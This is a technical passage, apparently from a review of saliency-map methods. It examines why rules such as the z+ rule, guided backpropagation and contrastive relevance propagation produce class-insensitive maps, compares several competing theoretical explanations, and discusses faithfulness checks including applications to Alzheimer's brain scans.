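This is enough to separate a zebra from an elephant standing next to it, but not to show which details of an animal's face are evidence for one breed over another, since the details come from the fixed pictures. Sixt and Landgraf object that the repair relies on convolutional networks mixing little information between distant places, and that the map is still insensitive to the later convolutional layers. The convergence measurements showed that it fails altogether in ResNet-50.

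Gu and colleagues proposed contrastive layer-wise relevance propagation, which computes two z+ maps, subtracts the second from the first, and sets negative differences to zero. The first map explains the chosen class. The second explains its opposite, which they model either by spreading the same score evenly over all the other classes or by reversing the sign of the class's weights in the last layer.

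Subtraction removes the part of the map that all classes share and leaves the class differences that the chain has not yet erased. In the earlier example with ten nonnegative layers, the maps for the two classes agreed to five decimal places. Their difference is about $(0.000006,-0.000006)$, so after rescaling, the contrastive maps are $(1,0)$ for the first class and $(0,1)$ for the second. These maps are as different as possible, although the chain has converged as much as before.

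In a long chain, the remainder can also approach rank one. The contrastive maps would then show a second fixed picture or its negative, depending on the class. Sixt and colleagues similarly object that subtracting the maps does not resolve the underlying convergence, and that the result resembles the faint difference between their cat and dog maps.

The remainder contains real information in a network like VGG-16. Gu and colleagues explained eight active fc1 units on a photograph that the network classified as a toyshop. The ordinary maps were almost identical, but the contrastive ones highlighted different toys, such as a lion, a gorilla and a panda. The researchers then covered the highest-ranked 9 by 9 pixel patch in each unit's map. In most cases, the unit whose patch they covered lost the most activation. These maps start at fc1, so the relevance passes only through convolutional layers,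 where differences in location survive longest.

Their evidence for better class maps is more mixed. On 50,000 ImageNet photographs, they covered the patch at each map's highest point and measured how far the score of the correct class fell. On AlexNet, the average drop rose from 0.162 for the ordinary maps to 0.209 and 0.203 for the two contrastive versions. On VGG-16, it rose only from 0.371 to 0.384 and 0.391. Guided backpropagation, which ignores the class, scored higher there, at 0.448, so a method can do well on this test just by finding the main object.

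Contrastive Excitation Backprop, from Zhang and colleagues, instead subtracts in the last fully connected layer, where it replaces the positive shares $Z^+$ with $Z^+-N^+$. Here $N^+$ contains the shares computed from the negated weights. Because the rest of the pass is linear, this gives the same result as subtracting two finished maps. The calculation is therefore the same as in Gu and colleagues' second version, except for the clipping at zero and the layer where the pass stops.

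The subtraction amounts to an alpha-beta rule with $\alpha=\beta=1$ in one layer. Each column of $Z^+-N^+$ sums to zero instead of one. The converged chain below preserves only this total, so the shared picture disappears and only the remainder is left. Sixt and colleagues point out that with more fully connected layers below the last one, the maps would become globally class-insensitive again.

Gibaru and Nyiri's (2026) activity-weighted rule restores negative contributions but not negative relevance. A unit's positive contributors receive a share of its relevance equal to the unit's activation divided by the largest activation in its layer, and its negative contributors receive the rest. If the positive share is 0.75, a unit with contributions of 3 and −1 passes 0.75 of its relevance to the first and 0.25 to the second. In the two-unit example, the gap between classes would then halve at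 each layer.

All the shares are nonnegative and sum to one, so the argument about merging columns applies in full. Counting inhibitory inputs is therefore not enough to preserve the class, because their relevance has to have the opposite sign. The rule's maps are more diffuse than those of the z+ rule. On ConvNeXt-Tiny, it has the highest faithfulness score of the rules tested, 0.249, against 0.216 for the repaired z+ rule.

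### Why the negative parts disappeared

The practical reason for dropping negative relevance was stability. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that $\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$ worked well on CaffeNet, while $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0$ was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet. With $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=1$, the sum of the absolute relevances can triple at every layer, so extra depth makes the instability worse. In ConvNeXt-Tiny, Gibaru and Nyiri found that a corrected version of this rule increased that sum to 21 times the logit. The 2017 overview also advised using fewer fully connected layers because relevance otherwise loses its connection to the predicted concept, a symptom of convergence that no one explained until three years later.

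The theoretical reason for the z+ rule was Deep Taylor Decomposition, which derives the rule from a root point, a nearby input at which a unit's output is zero. Gu and colleagues objected in 2018 that the derivation assumes a unit's relevance equals its activation, which is true only in the last layer. They also proved that, under this assumption, including the higher-order terms of the Taylor series gives the same rules, so the error from omitting those terms does not explain the identical maps.

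Sixt and Landgraf questioned the freedom to choose the root. If the search for a root moves from the input along a direction $v$, input $j$ receives the share

$$\frac{w_jv_j}{\sum_k w_kv_k}$$

of the unit's relevance. For the unit with weights $(2,-0.5)$ and inputs $(1,2)$ from the small two-class network, the z+ rule uses the root $(0.5,2)$, which gives the shares $(1,0)$. Shrinking both inputs to the root $(0,0)$ gives $(2,-1)$, which is the z-rule. Raising only the second input leads to the root $(1,4)$, where the sum is also zero, and gives all the credit to the input that held the unit back. None of these roots has a negative entry, so all three are possible inputs from a ReLU layer. The theory recommends some directions, but nothing in it rules out the others.

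The freedom matters more in deep networks, where the method applies Taylor's formula layer by layer. Sixt and Landgraf prove that if the root points stay fixed under small changes to a layer's input, the result for an input $x$ and root $\tilde x$ is

$$R(x)=R(\tilde x)+\nabla f_k(x)\odot(x-\tilde x),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. This is essentially the gradient times the input, the very signal that Deep Taylor Decomposition meant to improve on. The z+ rule escapes this result because its root moves with the input. The relevance in the layer below then also depends on how the root moves, and the theory hardly restricts that movement. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that a suitable choice of moving roots could justify any explanation at all.

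The standard rules violate the one restriction on the choice of root. In a ReLU network, Taylor's formula is exact only if the root lies in the same linear region as the input, meaning the gradient stays the same along some path between them. Sixt and Landgraf tested 1,000 random inputs to an untrained network with three layers of ten units, and every rule they tried sometimes placed roots outside the region. With the gamma rule, a blend of the z-rule and the z+ rule, only 38.7% of the roots had the same gradient as the input. This disproves any guarantee that the rules keep roots inside the region, but it does not show how often they fail to do so in VGG-16.

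More recently, Gibaru and Nyiri derived the z-rule, the z+ rule and the alpha-beta rule as solutions of a single optimization problem, which finds the relevance flow closest to a chosen reference. The z-rule uses the signed contributions as its reference, and the z+ rule uses only the positive ones. They state that their theorem does not determine which reference to use or guarantee that the resulting map is faithful, so the choice of rule is still open.

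A test on questions about computer-generated scenes, such as what colour a particular object is, also seemed to support the z+ rule. Arras and colleagues reported in 2022 that the rule highlighted the right object well, and suggested that convergence might matter only in networks with very many layers. Sixt and Landgraf trained a similar network to 93.5% accuracy and compared 1,000 maps. The map did not visibly change when they explained a wrong answer, but it changed when they asked a different question about the same scene.

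Both results occur because the network combines the question with the image features before the last layers produce an answer. A new question therefore changes the activations that the relevance matrices depend on, while a new answer changes only the starting vector. Sixt and Landgraf warn that retraining the last layers to answer "sphere" instead of "cube" would not change the map.

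## Input alignment and other rival explanations

Image recovery explains rules with a backward ReLU, and convergence to rank one explains rules that multiply nonnegative matrices. Zheng and colleagues propose one mechanism for both, which they call input alignment. They argue that guided backpropagation, RectGrad and the z+ rule all drop the terms that oppose the network's current activations, leaving a signal that points in roughly the same direction as the activations at each layer and finally as the image.

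### Filtering out opposition

Suppose a backward signal $u$ arrives at a layer with activations $h$. The filtering rule keeps an entry only if it agrees in sign with the activation:

$$u'_j=\begin{cases}u_j & \text{if } u_jh_j>0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Guided backpropagation uses two masks, which together keep a signal only if it is positive and arrives at an active unit. RectGrad replaces the cutoff of zero with a higher threshold. The z+ rule filters one step earlier, inside the sum over a unit's inputs, where it drops every negative contribution $w_{ij}h_j$. DeconvNet requires only that the signal be positive, so it also keeps positive signals at inactive units. The gradient map does not filter by sign.

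Dropping opposing terms cannot lower the signal's inner product with $h$ or make the signal longer, so the filter never lowers the cosine similarity between signal and activations, whatever the weights are. In the small two-class network used earlier to compare the rules, the hidden activations are $(3,1,0)$. The filter raises their cosine similarity with the starting vector for class A, $(1,-1,1)$, from 0.37 to 0.95. For class B, the similarity rises from 0.07 to 0.32.

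### Two conditions on the weights

The signal must also stay aligned when it passes through the weights to the next layer down. Zheng and colleagues prove two theorems about that step.

One explanation assumes isotropic weights, meaning that the weight vectors point in every direction equally often. As the number of weight vectors grows, the direction of the sum of the active ones approaches that of the input. Nie and colleagues' theorem for Gaussian weights is a special case, and the symmetry argument in its proof also works for other isotropic weights.

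Isotropy does not remove the dependence between layers that spoils the Gaussian argument in deep networks. The other theorem therefore replaces isotropy with a different condition, that a layer's weight vectors are orthogonal and equally long. A short calculation shows why this helps. Let each row of $W$ have length $\rho$, let $h=[Wx]^+$, and let $c$ be a signal that is zero at inactive units. Then $(W^Tc)^Tx=c^TWx=c^Th$, and the length of $W^Tc$ is $\rho\|c\|$, so

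$$s_{\cos}(W^Tc,\,x)=s_{\cos}(c,\,h)\;\frac{\|h\|}{\rho\|x\|}.$$

This identity is exact and involves no averages. The signal $c$ may depend on $W$ in any way, because only its similarity to the activations matters.

The last factor weakens the alignment at each layer, and the next filter strengthens it again. If a layer has as many units as inputs and its orthogonal weights point in random directions, about half of the squared length of $Wx$ lies in inactive units, and the factor is about 0.71. For wide layers of this kind, a starting vector unrelated to the activations has a cosine similarity of 0.45 with them after the first filter. The similarity rises to 0.64, 0.72 and 0.76 over the next three layers and levels off near 0.78. No filter follows at the pixels, so the map would have a cosine similarity of about 0.55 with the image. Under the plain gradient rule, an unrelated starting vector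 would stay unrelated.

Neither condition fits a trained network well. The first layer of VGG-16 has 64 filters with 27 weights each, so at most 27 of them can be mutually orthogonal. Filters in higher layers have enough weights to all be mutually orthogonal, but a filter at one position need not be orthogonal to the same filter at an overlapping position.

Alignment also does not imply class-insensitivity unless it is very strong. Two signals that each have a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the same activations can have a similarity of only 0.21 with each other. Even if both are aligned at 0.99, their similarity is only guaranteed to be at least 0.96. Under the z+ rule, Sixt and colleagues measured median similarities above 0.999999 between signals from different starting vectors, which alignment of ordinary strength does not explain. The signals for different classes must also share most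 of their unaligned part. Repeated backward ReLUs push these signals together in guided backpropagation, and the mixing of nonnegative columns does so in the z+ rule.

### Four tests of the theories

Zheng and colleagues designed several experiments to distinguish their explanation from older ones, and they interpret the results as support for input alignment. Some of these experiments can tell the explanations apart better than others.

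**Other random weights.** They drew random weights from Gaussian, ring-shaped and uniform distributions. This tests whether the Gaussian assumption matters, and shows that isotropy is the more natural condition. But it doesn't test the theorem of Nie and colleagues, who proved that Gaussian weights are sufficient for image recovery, not that other weights do worse. Their proof uses symmetry to find the direction of the result and the Gaussian formula only to find its length.

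If each weight is drawn independently from a uniform distribution, the weight vectors fill a square, or a cube in higher dimensions, and more of them point toward its corners. The effect is small but visible for two-pixel patches. When the patch is at 22.5 degrees, the average active weight vector points at 16.3 degrees. With many inputs, the difference between the two directions nearly vanishes, provided that no single input dominates the patch.

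Another experiment substitutes a modified rule into the backward pass one layer after another. By the calculation above, the order should matter. Filtering a few layers nearest the input should restore most of the alignment, but if only layers near the output are filtered, the signal should lose its alignment on the way back to the input.

The rank-one account makes a different prediction about the order, at least for the z+ rule. A matrix product with a rank-one factor has rank at most one. If the z+ rule in the top layers merges all classes into one vector, the z-rule in the lower layers cannot separate them again. The map would then look like noise but be the same for every class, up to scale and sign. So the experiment can distinguish the theories only if it measures both how much a map resembles the image and how much the maps for two classes resemble each other. The alignment theory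 mainly concerns the resemblance to the image.

In the third experiment, Zheng and colleagues tested the rank-one explanation by deleting most of the weights in the top layers instead of randomizing them, keeping only 0.25% of the inputs to the linear layers. If later layers could not influence the map, deletion should matter as little as randomization. If alignment is the explanation, deletion should matter more, because random weights still activate many units whose weight vectors average out to the input direction, whereas deletion leaves too few terms to average.

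The rank-one theorem no longer applies after the deletion, which weakens the argument. The theorem excludes matrices with zero columns or orthogonal columns, and deletion on this scale produces both. A unit in fc2 or fc3 keeps about 10 of its 4,096 inputs, and a unit in fc1 keeps about 63 of 25,088. If each unit keeps its own random selection, two units in fc3 share a surviving input about 2% of the time, and two units in fc1 about 15% of the time. Some of these shared inputs are inactive or have negative weights, so nearly all pairs of columns are orthogonal. If half of the units below are active, a unit with ten random inputs has no positive contribution about 6% of the time, which gives a zero column. The sparse matrices that Sixt and colleagues simulated converged quickly, but half of their entries were nonzero, compared with one in 400 here.

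One could also delete the same inputs for every unit. The columns would then overlap, but relevance could enter the convolutional layers at only 63 places, spread over a 7 by 7 grid. On average, about 13 of the 49 positions would receive nothing. VGG-16's convolutional layers merge channels much faster than they merge distant positions, so those parts of the map would be dark. Either way, the rank-one account of VGG-16 also predicts that deletion changes the map, so the test doesn't distinguish between the two theories.

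In the last experiment, the backward pass started from only the largest 10% of activations or only the smallest 10%. In a single random layer, this choice should make a large difference, because the most active tenth of the active Gaussian units respond about 33 times as strongly as the least active tenth, and the weights of strongly responding units lie closer to the input. It would take about a thousand times as many of the weakest units for their summed weights to lie as close to the input.

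In a deep network, filters in the lower layers can rebuild the alignment, so the alignment explanation predicts an image-like map from either starting vector. The rank-one explanation predicts the same, because it implies that the starting vector doesn't matter. The test therefore does little to distinguish the two. It is much more informative about an explanation based on the size of activations.

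### Large activations stay large

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, began with a contradiction between two ways of judging saliency maps. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks, including ResNet-50, they blurred the 30 regions of each photograph that scored highest in the saliency map and measured how far the network's output score fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation did clearly better than the gradient-based methods. They then randomized the networks from the output downward, a test that favors methods whose maps change most. Guided backpropagation did poorly on this test, and the gradient-based methods did well.

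Part of the contradiction comes from how the maps are compared. Binder and colleagues prove that the expected structural similarity between two maps with non-negative covariance is lowest when the maps are uncorrelated. A method that returned fresh random noise each time would therefore score very well. Gradient maps of deep networks resemble noise, so they have an advantage in the ranking that is unrelated to the weights.

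The other part comes from the networks. Randomizing the top layers leaves the activations below them untouched, and Binder and colleagues argue that large activations will probably dominate whatever the new weights are. Take a set $X_L$ of large activations and a set $X_S$ of small ones, and let every large one be at least $K$ times as big as every small one. Both sets feed the same unit through random weights from a normal distribution with mean zero. If the large set's total contribution is positive, the probability that the small set's contribution exceeds it is at most

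$$\frac12-\frac1\pi\arctan\!\left(\frac{K}{\gamma}\right),\qquad \gamma=\sqrt{\frac{|X_S|}{|X_L|}},$$

where $|X|$ is the number of activations in a set. If $K=5$ and the sets are equally large, the probability is at most 6%. With nine times as many small activations as large ones, it is at most 17%. Binder and colleagues estimated these probabilities from the activations of their three trained networks and found them low.

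For the z+ rule, one can go further. If a wide layer has random weights and many of its units carry relevance, the differences between individual weights average out, and input $j$ receives a share of about

$$\frac{h_{l-1,j}}{\sum_k h_{l-1,k}} .$$

The relevance then copies the activations, and new random weights give the same copy. A single output unit does not average enough to produce this copy. It ignores about half of its inputs, and its relevance has cosine similarity of only about 0.56 with the activations. Adding another wide random layer brings the similarity close to 1. In this case, the activation-scale explanation, alignment and the merging of columns all describe the same calculation.

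Zheng and colleagues attribute the insensitivity to the filter, not to the scale of activations. The scope of Binder and colleagues' theorem supports this view. The theorem concerns only the forward pass and applies to every method, as Binder and colleagues stress, so it cannot explain why randomizing the same layers changes the gradient map but not the guided backpropagation map. It does explain why bright regions often stay in place even in maps whose signs change, such as the gradient-times-input maps in which the bird's outline survived.

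The theorem also covers a single unit, and Binder and colleagues use examples to support extending it to a whole network. In the main example, they randomized VGG-16 above its twelfth layer with five different seeds. Contours such as a face, a hat and the outline of a fish kept their relevance, and a lake surface stayed irrelevant. But their version of relevance propagation used the z-rule in the fully connected layers, so the example shows partial similarity rather than the near-identity that needs explaining.

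Skip connections help preserve a network's output and relevance, as well as its activations, when a layer is randomized. When Binder and colleagues randomized one convolutional layer near the end of ResNet-34, many of the 1,000 logits still correlated with their old values because the skip connection bypassed that layer. The relevance that passed through the skip connection hardly changed, while the smaller part that passed through the new weights changed a lot. A map should stay similar if the network's output does. VGG-16 has no skip connections, so this does not help explain its maps.

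*There and Back Again* (2020) attributes class-insensitivity to the features themselves. In networks trained on the image datasets ImageNet and PASCAL VOC, features depend less on the class the closer they are to the input. This is a good reason to compute saliency maps at later layers, where class information is easier to find, and the paper reports that combining maps from several layers localizes objects better than the best single layer. But it cannot be the main reason that modified backpropagation maps are class-insensitive at the pixels, because the gradient map passes through the same features and still changes with the class.

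### From an unchanged map to an unexplained decision

Sixt and colleagues conclude from their measurements that a method that ignores the last layer cannot explain the network's decision faithfully, because that layer takes part in the decision. Nie and colleagues similarly say that guided backpropagation and DeconvNet are, in principle, unrelated to the network's decision-making.

The inference assumes that an explanation should change if the reasons for the decision change. For example, if one network's last layer outputs the first of two pixels and another's outputs the second, a method that returns the same map for both networks gives a wrong map for at least one of them.

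Binder and colleagues object to the stronger demand that the map change as much as possible. If the early layers do not respond to a pixel, no later layer can use it, so a faithful method should give it a low score both before and after randomization. Such pixels legitimately make the two maps more similar. The argument does not apply to pixels that the early layers respond to but the classifier does not use. For example, every convolutional layer may respond to grass that has no influence on the score for "dog". If randomizing fc3 makes the network rely on the grass, a faithful map has to change.

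Binder and colleagues accept that perturbing the weights should change the network's predictions and therefore the explanation. They would keep randomization as a yes-or-no test of whether the explanation changes at all, but would not use it to rank the methods that pass. The z+ rule has trouble with even this weaker test when only the last layer of VGG-16 is randomized, because the map stays almost identical except for its sign.

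Zheng and colleagues offer another defense of the maps, arguing that they show the information the network uses and should not be read as scores for each pixel. On this reading, the blank background in a trained network's guided backpropagation map shows what the network has filtered out during the forward pass. The experiments with partly trained networks support a narrower claim, that the map can show which information the convolutional layers make available but not which part of it the classifier uses. That can still be worth knowing, for instance if the object is missing from the map. But it doesn't explain why the network chose the label, which is what most users want to learn from a saliency map.

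For some tasks, the difference may matter less. Sixt and colleagues concede that low-level features can be enough to detect Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, and they cite *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions* (Böhle, Eitel and colleagues, 2019), which applied relevance propagation to such scans. The evidence there is loss of brain tissue, which is visible locally, and the network doesn't have to tell a thousand classes apart. A map that reliably showed where the early layers had detected shrinkage would be useful even if it ignored the last layer.

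A later study of the same task, *Improving 3D convolutional neural network comprehensibility via interactive visualization of relevance maps*, compared its maps with anatomy. Alzheimer's disease shrinks the hippocampus. In one group of participants, relevance inside the hippocampus correlated with its volume at −0.87, so smaller hippocampi tended to receive more relevance. Across ten models trained on different parts of the data, the median correlation was −0.84, although one model reached only −0.44. The researchers also dimmed a 30-millimetre cube at different places in one healthy person's scan to imitate tissue loss. This raised the predicted probability of disease in much the same regions that the average relevance maps highlighted.

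The correlation is less conclusive than it looks. Relevance propagation distributes the network's score, so a higher score means more relevance nearly everywhere, and the score itself rises as the hippocampus shrinks. Relevance over the whole brain already correlated at −0.62 with hippocampus volume, so only the difference between −0.62 and −0.87 is evidence that the maps put the relevance in the right place. In the same group, the network was also hardly better than hippocampus volume alone, a much simpler measure, at separating patients with dementia from healthy people. The area under the curve, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, was 0.953 for the network and 0.943 for hippocampus volume.

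These maps do not show that ignoring the later layers is harmless, either, because the study used the z+ rule only in the convolutional layers. The fully connected layers hold nearly all of the network's roughly 700,000 weights, and there the study used the z-rule, which keeps negative relevance, with a small constant in the denominator. The researchers report no test with randomized weights, so the study does not show how much of the pattern comes from the trained classifier and how much would appear on any scan with a small hippocampus. The review *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* describes an Alzheimer's study in which relevance propagation separated the classes better than guided backpropagation did, yet the studies it covers agree that the hippocampus matters.

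Agreement with anatomy can't replace a test of faithfulness, though it is tempting to use it that way because saliency maps have no ground truth, as *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out. A doctor already knows that the hippocampus matters, so a map is most needed when a network relies on something else, such as a marking left by one hospital's scanner. If the early layers respond to both the marking and the hippocampus, and only the last layers determine which one affects the output, a map that ignores those last layers can highlight the hippocampus whichever one the network uses.
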